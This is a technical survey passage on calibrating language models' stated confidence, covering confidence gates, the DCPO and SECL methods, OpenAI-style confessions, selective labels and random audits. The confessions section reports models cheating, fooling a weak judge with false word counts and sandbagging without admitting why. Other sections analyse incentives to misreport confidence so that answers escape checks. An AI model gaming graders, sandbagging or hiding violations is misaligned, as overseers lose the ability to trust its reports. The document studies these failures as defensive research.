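The comparison below pools all the test questions. RLCR used an external gate that withheld any answer with a stated confidence below the target, $t$. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%. The score gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so it also penalises needless abstention.

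| Size and method | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, RLVR | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR with gate | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B, RLVR | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR with gate | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

RLEC kept almost all of the ability that ordinary RLVR produces, and with the larger model it beat RLCR on both measures. The results for the smaller model are less clear, because RLCR had the better score and its larger shortfall may be partly an artefact. The shortfall was exactly 0.090 on four of the eight datasets, including one where RLCR answered 93% of questions correctly. The calculation would give 0.090 if the model never stated confidence of 90% or more and its accuracy at that target was counted as zero.

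RLEC also allows finer control over abstention. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the researchers raised the target in steps of one percentage point and sampled 1,024 answers per problem at each step. Abstention rose smoothly, and wrong answers disappeared much faster than right ones. The RLCR model in the comparison stated confidence only in steps of ten points, so an external threshold could not separate its answers more finely than that. At the same abstention rate, however, the two methods had similar error rates. RLEC's main advantage was that it could abstain more often when the user asked for high reliability.

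Both methods did badly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger RLEC model's average shortfall was 0.368, almost the same as with RLCR or RLVR. This means that, across the targets, only about a tenth of the answers it chose to give were right. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, the shortfall was 0.209. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model fewer solvable questions to pick out. The training data may also have contributed, since mathematics problems and questions with supporting text give a model little practice in judging whether it remembers an obscure fact.

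## Does it help to train the confidence report separately from the answer?

Training the confidence report separately can improve calibration without making the answers less accurate. Most designs use separate rewards for the answer and the confidence report but train the same model parameters for both, so training one can still affect the other. Separate training also can't correct a mistake that neither the model nor its training signal detects.

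Training the confidence report separately is meant to remove any incentive for the answer or the report to distort the other. If the answer's reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, a model gains nothing by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. The model also loses no reward by admitting doubt, provided a report on a wrong answer can earn as much as a report on a right one.

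Suppose a model answers a question four times under RLCR, which rewards correctness and calibration together. With one shared reward, every token in a response gets the same advantage. With separate rewards, the answer tokens get an advantage based on correctness, and the confidence tokens get one based on the Brier score. The table shows each reward minus its average over the four responses.

| Answer and stated confidence | Shared reward, all tokens | Separate rewards, answer | Separate rewards, confidence |
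|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% | +0.90 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| Right, 10% | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.40 |
| Wrong, 10% | −0.10 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Wrong, 90% | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Under the shared reward, the right answer stated with 10% confidence gets almost no credit, and training slightly discourages the sensible report of 10% on the wrong answer. This is mostly noise for the confidence tokens and averages out over many samples, because the correctness reward is the same whatever number follows a given answer. It doesn't average out for the answer tokens, because the Brier score changes the reward each answer gets.

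### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that joint training also has a deeper problem. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is right and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi(y)$ be its confidence. Let $A$ and $C$ be the averages of $R$ and $\phi$ over the model's responses to a question, so that $A$ is its accuracy and $C$ its average confidence. The calibration objective is $J_{\text{cal}} = -\ell(C, A)$, where $\ell$ measures the gap between the two. For an overconfident model whose right responses tend to have higher confidence, they derive

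$$\langle \nabla A, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi) < 0.$$

The product on the left compares the two directions of training, measuring parameter changes by their effect on the output probabilities. If it is negative, a small step towards better calibration lowers accuracy.

For example, a model might give a right response with 90% confidence half the time and a wrong one with 70% confidence the other half. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%. If it can only change how often it gives each response, it can lower its average confidence only by giving the wrong response more often.

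However, the derivation treats accuracy as fixed inside the calibration error, when raising accuracy also narrows the gap. If the model gives the right response 60% of the time instead of 50%, its average confidence rises only from 80% to 82%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22. With $\ell = (C-A)^2$, including this effect changes the product to

$$2(C-A)\,[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R,\phi)],$$

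which is never negative for an overconfident model, because $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. The claimed conflict therefore arises only when training lowers confidence towards a fixed accuracy target. It doesn't describe RLCR, whose penalty favours right answers when a model is overconfident.

### Separate rewards within one response

In Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. The correctness reward affects only the tokens before the marker, and the confidence reward only those after it. DCPO may still help for the simpler reason that each group of tokens gets a clearer signal.

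The confidence reward for response $i$ is

$$-\left|\,q_i - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\bar z + \tfrac{1}{2} z_i\right)\right|,$$

where $q_i$ is the stated confidence, $z_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar z$ is the share of right answers among the eight sampled for that question. The target has the same form as the one in CalibSFT, but it uses the model's current answers instead of the original model's. Group accuracy gives a steadier target than a single outcome. If the model has a 50% chance of being right, one outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of eight has one of 0.18.

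Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest average confidence if the reward is a proper scoring rule, but DCPO's reward uses the absolute difference, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers to a question right and can't tell which ones. The targets are 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. Reporting 85% every time gives an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.21 for reporting the honest 70%. Including group accuracy in the target limits this exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

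They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and, separately, on code. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests and three code tests.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, code | ECE, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 51.4% | 0.287 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 48.2% | 0.186 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 51.5% | 0.175 |
| DCPO without separation | 57.3% | 0.258 | – | – |

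DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was accuracy, since the two had similar expected calibration error (ECE). The accuracy gap came from small competition sets, such as the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where DCPO scored 41.6% and RLCR 32.8%. On MATH-500, by far the largest mathematics test, both were 90.2% accurate, with an ECE of about 0.05. The model trained only on correctness was 60.4% accurate in mathematics when the prompt didn't ask for confidence, about the same as DCPO.

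The last row of the table is the most direct test of separation. Training the answer and the confidence report together instead made both accuracy and calibration worse. But this joint version was also much worse calibrated than RLCR, so it may not show how well joint training can work.

Both parts of the confidence target also mattered. With group accuracy alone, ECE rose to 0.209, since every answer to a question then had the same target, whether it was right or wrong. With only the individual outcomes, ECE was 0.138 but accuracy fell to 58.7%.

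As that drop in accuracy suggests, DCPO doesn't fully separate the two tasks. The confidence reward never directly credits the answer tokens, but it changes parameters that also produce the answers. Ma and colleagues also tried predicting correctness with a separate network, which couldn't affect the answers but still needed informative inputs. Using the 20 highest token log probabilities, it did poorly, with an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of 0.575.

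### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) rewards a different kind of report separately from the answer. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, OpenAI prompted it for a confession that listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and described any uncertainties. A reward model scored the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer. The model could therefore cheat on a task, keep the reward for cheating, and receive another for admitting it.

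A gate could use a confession much as it would use a probability, for instance by withholding answers that the model flags as having broken an instruction.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions, hallucinations and scheming. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the model would have failed to confess a higher share of its violations. For example, if it broke an instruction in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess about 11% of its violations.

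Another experiment tested whether the model would learn to deceive the judge of its confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and a weak model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the true count, and the judge increasingly accepted these answers. Yet the model's confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all its failures.

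*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing chances of success. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick gets more reward on average. Even if denying the trick also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, admitting it gets more reward on average whenever the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time. This is plausible because the model can point to what it did, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for unknown ones.

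The argument only works if the model knows it did something wrong. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. These errors are also the most dangerous for a confidence gate, because nothing in the report would lead the gate to withhold the answer. The honesty judge didn't have the correct answers either, so a mistaken claim of success could earn a full reward if the judge made the same mistake. DCPO at least compares each report with an outside check.

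The argument would also weaken if a model learned which false denials of error its judge accepts. Checking a claim that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking the original answer.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to state that it had failed an objective, rather than just express uncertainty about it. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment.

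Even when a model answers the form's questions honestly, its confession can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, which Barak and colleagues call "unknown-unknowns". The model's written reasoning can reveal such problems. In an early comparison, a monitoring model often did worse with confessions than with the written reasoning, though confessions improved the results in some cases. Many of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias rather than wrongdoing, so they didn't suit confessions well.

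Feeding the gate's output back into training can undo the separation between the confidence report and the answer. If developers penalise an answer because the model confessed to a violation, they create an incentive for violations that the model won't recognise or report. If the penalty also applies to the confession tokens, it directly encourages the model to deny violations. The same problem arises with numerical confidence if the gate rewards only answers with high reported confidence.

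### Training only the confidence token

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to report confidence in answers it has already given. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a loss on the confidence token alone. The model answers a question, and the method reads the probability $p_i$ that it assigns to each possible confidence $i$ from 0 to $N$, with $N = 100$ for percentages. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

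$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} p_i\left(z-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

For instance, if the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.9 and "20" a probability of 0.1, the loss is $0.9\times0.81 + 0.1\times0.04 = 0.733$. Like the Brier score, this loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to the answer's true chance of being right.

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence values the model samples, while this loss adjusts all of them at once. But the adjustment is still small for values to which the model assigns very low probability.

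Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and on four other datasets, which cover school mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions. The table shows the ECE before and after training.

| Model | HotpotQA | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 to 0.041 | 0.226 to 0.125 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 to 0.103 | 0.380 to 0.210 |
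| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 to 0.421 | 0.315 to 0.254 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but Qwen stayed badly miscalibrated even on the dataset it trained on.

### Why the training data must include low confidence

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on repeated sampling. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer along with that confidence.

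Cacioli registered the method and the criteria for success in advance. The plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%. The model learned to report 95% whatever the question, because it could do well in training that way. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the plan required Cacioli to stop.

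Cacioli then ran an exploratory version that included all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not just from learning the format.

The confidence report had become almost a yes-or-no judgement, with 498 of 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and 494 at 5%. These numbers were too extreme, since about 77% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 22% of the low-confidence ones. A gate could still use the report to separate the two groups, but its threshold couldn't be adjusted gradually. Most of the training targets had been extreme too, because the model had been either always right or always wrong on 85% of the training questions.

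The failed filter resembles a confidence gate that selects training data. It removed the questions the model usually got wrong, and with them the examples of when to report low confidence. A developer who trains the confidence report only on answers that pass a gate risks the same failure.

Cacioli trained the model on the answer tokens as well as the confidence report, so the method didn't separate the two. Accuracy fell by about 7.5 percentage points with or without the filter, so the false answers in the full dataset can't be the only cause. Cacioli suggests having the model reproduce its original answer exactly and learn only the confidence that follows. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the format of the answers changed too, which makes this gain hard to interpret.

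Cacioli calls the training signal self-consistency, but it counts right answers and therefore requires an answer key. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its sample agreement would be 100%, but its confidence target would be 5%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to report its success rate, but not that reporting agreement alone would work.

### Learning from the model's own judgement

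SECL, the method in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, needs no answer key. It asks the original model whether its answer is correct and reads the probability of the token "True". Because models tend to agree with any answer they are shown, SECL compares this probability with the probabilities of "True" for alternative answers. The result is the judgement $j$, which is the target for the stated confidence $c$.

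The training target moves only part of the way:

$$c + 0.5\times\text{clip}(j-c,\,-0.15,\,0.15),$$

where clip limits the difference to 15 percentage points in either direction. If the model states 90% confidence but judges its answer only 30% likely to be right, the target is 82.5%. Small steps limit the damage when a single judgement is wrong. SECL updates only a small set of added parameters, about 0.01% to 0.02% of the total, and trains in bursts when the model's output entropy suggests that the type of question has changed.

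A later thesis, also called *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, explains why the judge has to stay frozen. If the updated model judged itself, any drift in its confidence could shift its next training target, which would cause more drift.

The researchers tested SECL on 2,000 questions covering mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

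| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

ECE fell for all four models, but AUROC also fell for three of them. The training brought overall confidence closer to accuracy, but the models picked up little of the judgement's ability to rank answers. A gate would sort these answers better by using the judgement directly, though that takes about six times as much computation as a single answer.

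The order of the datasets also affected the results. With the four datasets in reverse order, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ECE fell only to 0.189. Qwen2.5-3B's judgement was slightly worse calibrated than its stated confidence to begin with, and SECL brought no improvement.

### A faithful report can still be wrong

A model can accurately report an internal signal even when the signal is wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a report of 100% agreement is accurate but badly misleading, and more training on agreement wouldn't fix that.

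In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn to describe its own behaviour without being told the correct description. They taught a model to simulate flips of named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For some coins, they then rewarded the model for stating a chance that predicted its own simulated flips. They measured how well the stated chances matched the model's flips using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect match. On coins not used in this second stage, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

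The stated chances also matched the coins' true chances about equally well, because the model had already learned to simulate the coins accurately. If its simulations had been wrong, the same reward would have taught it to state the wrong chances. Likewise, a confidence report trained on an internal signal is useful to a gate only if that signal predicts whether the answer is correct.

When SECL trained the confidence report with sample agreement as the target, the report had an AUROC of 0.443, which is worse than chance. Agreement used directly had an AUROC of 0.728. SECL attributes the report's poor calibration to faithful copying of an overconfident signal, but faithful copying would not explain the drop in AUROC. The model seems to have learned to report high confidence without learning when agreement was low.

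### Does the training carry over to other questions?

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that confidence training carried over to new subjects but mostly not to a new way of asking about confidence. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. To set the confidence targets, they measured how much repeated samples agreed, then used known answers to check how accurate the model usually was at each level of agreement. If answers with complete agreement were right 80% of the time, the target would be about 80%. This corrects the average level of confidence, but a mistake the model repeats gets the same target as a right answer it repeats just as often.

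In one task, the model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it thought it was more likely to answer correctly. The table shows the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's confidence ratings on three datasets it had not trained on, covering common misconceptions, medicine and law.

| Test set | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
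|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings improved ratings on new subjects, though the gain on LegalBench wasn't statistically clear and expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulQA rose from 0.10 to 0.18. It didn't consistently improve comparisons, although the model got better at picking the medical question it would answer correctly. Training on comparisons didn't improve ratings. Training on both tasks gave the best ratings on all three datasets.

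Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate skills that joint training can partly connect. Results for the larger Llama model only partly support this, because joint training improved its ratings but not its comparisons. Li and colleagues found better transfer when the task stayed the same and only the scale changed. When asked for high, medium or low confidence, models trained to give percentages also ranked their answers better than the alternatives did.

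The training task should match the decision the gate makes. A gate with a fixed threshold needs training on confidence ratings. One that sends the most doubtful answers in a batch to a reviewer might use comparisons between answers instead, and training on ratings alone may not improve those comparisons.

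## What happens when only some answers are ever checked?

If a gate sends only a model's unsure answers to a person, nobody corrects its confident errors, and the labels don't show that those errors exist. Training may also stop rewarding honest confidence, because a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that honest reports score best when the reported number decides whether the answer is scored at all. In theory, checking a random sample of the answers that pass the gate solves both problems, but rare checks make training noisy.

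### How the labels mislead

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. The gate passes 800 answers, of which 40 are wrong, and a reviewer labels the other 200, of which 80 are wrong. The model's accuracy is 88% overall but 60% on the labelled answers.

An operator would expect the held-back answers to be worse than average, so this gap alone may do little harm. Changes over time are more misleading. Suppose the developers fine-tune the model on the 200 corrections, then give it another 1,000 questions, and the gate again passes 800 answers.

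| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 labelled answers | 80 | 40 |
| Errors among the 800 passed answers | 40 | 100 |
| Accuracy on the labelled answers | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy on all answers | 88% | 86% |

The labels show a large improvement, although the model has become less accurate. They would look the same if the errors among the passed answers had fallen to zero. Recalibration has the same problem, because the operator has labels only for answers with confidence below the threshold. Those labels may show that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, but the operator can only guess how often answers given at 95% are right.

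Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it for bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant. A confidence gate reverses the pattern, because its operator sees outcomes for the answers the gate holds back rather than the ones it releases. The problem still arises in evaluating AI systems that assist human decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the available data come from the same decision process that people want to improve.

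Lakkaraju and colleagues' method uses differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, which reveals outcomes that are missing from the strict judge's cases. A gate with one fixed threshold has no such variation, but an operator could create some, for example by sending a random tenth of the questions through a gate with a threshold of 99% instead of 90%. This would provide labels for some of the answers with confidence between the two thresholds.

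In bail data, the labelled and unlabelled cases may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, a problem that Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) study. For example, a judge may react to something in the courtroom that is missing from the file. A confidence gate avoids this problem because the recorded score alone decides which answers get a label. But answers above the threshold never get one, so there are no labelled answers at those confidence levels to represent them.

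Another approach is to fill in the missing labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) does this for human decisions, treating consistency among experts as a sign of correctness. The nearest equivalent for a gate would be to treat the model's consistent answers as correct, but that would add its repeated errors to the training data as correct answers.

### When stated confidence decides whether an answer is scored

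Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. A gate doesn't usually change whether an answer is right, but it changes whether anyone finds out, which is enough to break a proper scoring rule's guarantee that honest forecasts get the best expected score.

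The RLCR reward is $z - (q-z)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a reviewer checks only answers with a stated confidence below 90%, the developers have to choose a reward for the unchecked answers.

If training counts unchecked answers as right, a model does best by claiming complete certainty about everything. Stating 100% confidence earns the maximum reward of 1 every time, while a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn only 0.36 on average by stating 60%.

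If unchecked answers earn zero, the model can instead have an incentive to understate its confidence. A model with a 95% chance of being right earns nothing for reporting 95%, but about 0.90 on average for reporting 89%, because the lower figure gets the answer checked. The developers could also leave unchecked answers out of training. That removes both rewards, but it also means that confident mistakes are never penalized.

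*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) analyses the general problem of paying an expert whose forecasts determine which action someone takes. In its example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. Existing forecasts put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3. The company uses a version of the Brier score to pay the expert for improving the forecast for the investment it chooses.

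If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar and never tests the false claim about wind. The expert then earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast. The scoring rule is proper for each forecast separately, yet the expert earns more by lying, and the company makes the worse investment.

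Chen and colleagues prove that an honest report is reliably the best one only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts. With a single expert, there are exceptions, but they are rare. The company must also divide each score by the chance of the action that produced it. For a gate, let $c(q)$ be the chance that someone checks an answer with stated confidence $q$, and let $S(q,z)$ be a proper score. If a checked answer earns $S(q,z)/c(q)$ and an unchecked one earns 0, the average reward is

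$$c(q)\cdot\frac{S(q,z)}{c(q)} + \bigl(1-c(q)\bigr)\cdot 0 = S(q,z).$$

The chance of a check cancels out, and the model faces the same average reward as if someone checked every answer.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who can grade only one question on each student's test. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they neglect the others. The assistant has to give every question some chance of being graded and put more weight on those that were less likely to be chosen.

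They also suggest avoiding random choices by asking the expert for a recommendation and paying the expert a share of the resulting profit. This works because the company sees how its chosen investment turns out. It wouldn't work for a gate whose operator never learns whether the passed answers were right.

### When the report changes the outcome

Stated confidence can also affect the label itself. Suppose a reviewer sees the model's confidence and leans towards it when judging the answer. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, has a simple model of this kind of influence. If the original probability is $p$ and the report is $q$, the new probability is

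$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the influence. Under the Brier score with $\alpha$ below one half, the best report is

$$q = p + \frac{\alpha(2p-1)}{2-4\alpha},$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. If $p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the best report is 76.7%, after which the reviewer accepts the answer 71.3% of the time. An honest report of 70% would have been exactly right, but the exaggerated one scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable.

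Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a report as honest if it matches what the expert believes after making it. They show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score is almost never honest, whatever smooth proper scoring rule is used. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

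They also found that the error shrinks as the report's influence shrinks. When an event has two possible outcomes and the report's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can make the best report as close to honest as desired. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. A gate that predicts only whether an answer is right falls under the two-outcome case. Hiding the model's confidence from reviewers would remove this particular influence.

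Chan adds an audit whose expected penalty grows with the squared distance between the report and the original probability. In the example above, a penalty of five times the squared distance would lower the best report from 76.7% to 70.7%, and no finite penalty would lower it to exactly 70%. But the auditor would have to know the original probability, and a reviewer who checks one answer learns only whether it is right. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

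### Random audits

A more practical audit checks a random sample of the passed answers and penalises the errors it finds. The reward can be worked out for a model that chooses between passing an answer and holding it back. Let passing earn 1, holding back earn $h$, and each error found by an audit cost $L$. If auditors check a share $a$ of the passed answers, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

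$$1 - a(1-p)L$$

if it passes. The model should pass it when this is greater than $h$, which means when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1-h}{aL}.$$

To make the model pass only answers above a confidence $t$, the developers therefore need

$$L = \frac{1-h}{a(1-t)}.$$

Suppose that holding back earns 0.5, auditors check 5% of passed answers, and the target confidence is 90%. Then the penalty should be $L = 0.5/(0.05\times0.1) = 100$. Passing an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.75 on average, which is better than holding it back. At 80%, passing earns zero on average, so holding back is better. If the developers set the penalty at 10, passing any answer would earn at least 0.5 on average, even if it was certain to be wrong, so the audits would give the model no incentive to hold back.

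If auditors checked every passed answer, a penalty of 5 would be enough. Checking one answer in 20 requires a penalty 20 times as large, or 100. Chen and colleagues make the same correction when they divide by the probability of an action.

This calculation assumes that training follows the average reward. The standard form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) may not, because it divides by each group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a large but rare penalty. Suppose a model gives eight wrong responses to a question, passing six and holding back two. With the numbers above, passing a wrong answer earns −4 on average, so the model should learn to hold back.

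The chance that auditors check none of the six passed answers is 74%. In that case, each passed answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each held-back answer has −1.73. If the auditors catch one error, the penalty of 100 inflates the standard deviation, so each held-back answer gets an advantage of only +0.37. Averaged over all audit results, the update makes passing more likely. Without division by the standard deviation, it makes holding back more likely, as intended. For a related reason, He and colleagues removed the division. The audit example is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it suggests that developers should check how their algorithm handles rare penalties.

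### Weighting the audited answers

Audited answers need the same kind of weighting when an operator uses them to estimate accuracy. In the first batch of 1,000 answers, a 5% audit checks 40 of the 800 passed answers and finds, on average, 2 of their 40 errors. Combining the 40 audited answers with the 200 held-back answers, without weighting, gives 82 errors among 240 labelled answers, or an accuracy of 66%. This is still far too low, because held-back answers make up most of the labelled sample.

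Each audited answer had a 1 in 20 chance of being checked, so it should count as 20 answers. Each held-back answer was certain to be checked, so it counts as one. The estimate becomes $80 + 20\times2 = 120$ errors, which gives the correct accuracy of 88%.

More generally, let $a_i$ be the chance of checking answer $i$, let $A_i$ be 1 if someone checks it and 0 otherwise, and let $x_i$ be the quantity of interest, such as an error or a training loss. Then

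$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{A_i}{a_i}\,x_i\right] = \frac{a_i}{a_i}\,x_i = x_i.$$

The weighted sample therefore gives the right total on average, provided that $a_i$ is known and never zero. Because $a_i$ can vary between answers, an operator could audit medical answers more often than trivia, as long as the weights reflect the difference.

The weighted estimate can still be far off in a single batch. A 5% audit would miss all 40 errors in about one batch in eight, and the operator would then estimate 92% accuracy. If the audit found four errors, the estimate would be 84%. Pooling ten similar batches would provide 400 audited answers and reduce the standard error of the estimated error rate among passed answers to about 1 percentage point.

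The same weights apply when developers train on the audited answers. Without them, confident errors would have only a twentieth of the influence they would have with full labels. Auditing fewer answers saves reviewers' time, but it requires larger weights, which make training less predictable by letting a few unusual answers dominate an update. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, prove a similar result for payments to experts: the largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance of some action approaches zero.

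### Training for escalation with full labels

Two methods train small models specifically to escalate the right questions, and both avoid the missing-label problem by using a label for every training example. The first is Gatekeeper, which Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) introduced in *I Know What I Don't Know*. It fine-tunes a model that has already learned its task, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

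For right predictions, the usual loss raises the probability of the correct output. For wrong predictions, the loss is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which pushes the model to give every option the same probability. With language models, the loss applies to each token, and the gate escalates an answer if the average entropy of its token probabilities is too high.

The researchers tested Gatekeeper on school science, general knowledge and mathematics, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that could escalate questions to a 7-billion-parameter one. They measured how much of the possible improvement over random escalation each gate achieved. Gatekeeper increased this share about 7-fold on the easy version of a science test called ARC and about 10-fold on the hard version. Telling the model in the prompt to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, didn't reliably help.

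A low $\alpha$, which puts more weight on reducing confidence in wrong answers, gave the best escalation but made the small model less accurate. A high $\alpha$ kept accuracy close to the original level but improved escalation less. Rabanser and colleagues describe the small model as unlearning harder questions to concentrate on easier ones. This can help if the large model answers the hard questions well, but not if the small model sometimes has to answer without it.

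Gatekeeper can use the large model's outputs as labels instead of true answers. This makes it cheaper to label every example, but any mistake the two models share then counts as correct, and training makes the small model more confident in it.

The second method is Self-REF, from Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*. It adds two new tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for confident and one for unconfident. The original model answers every training question, and the researchers attach the confident token to its right answers and the unconfident token to its wrong ones. They then fine-tune the model on these examples, but exclude the text of the wrong answers from the loss, so the model learns to doubt its errors without learning to repeat them. The confidence score is

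$$\frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}.$$

Chuang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that could escalate questions to a 70-billion-parameter one. The table shows the share of questions the small model had to escalate for the pair to match the large model's accuracy alone. The comparison method uses the answer's token probability after ordinary fine-tuning.

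| Test | Self-REF | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39% | 90% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 49% | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65% | 70% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 40% | 80% |

On MMLU, this halved the average time per token. Part of the benefit may have come from fine-tuning the small model on the task, since the large model wasn't fine-tuned on it.

Better escalation didn't always mean better calibration. On MMLU, Self-REF had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than token probability (0.040 against 0.081) but a much worse Brier score (0.320 against 0.206). Its advantage also shrank on questions unlike its training data. The Llama model trained on OpenBookQA had to escalate about 70% of MMLU questions instead of 39%.

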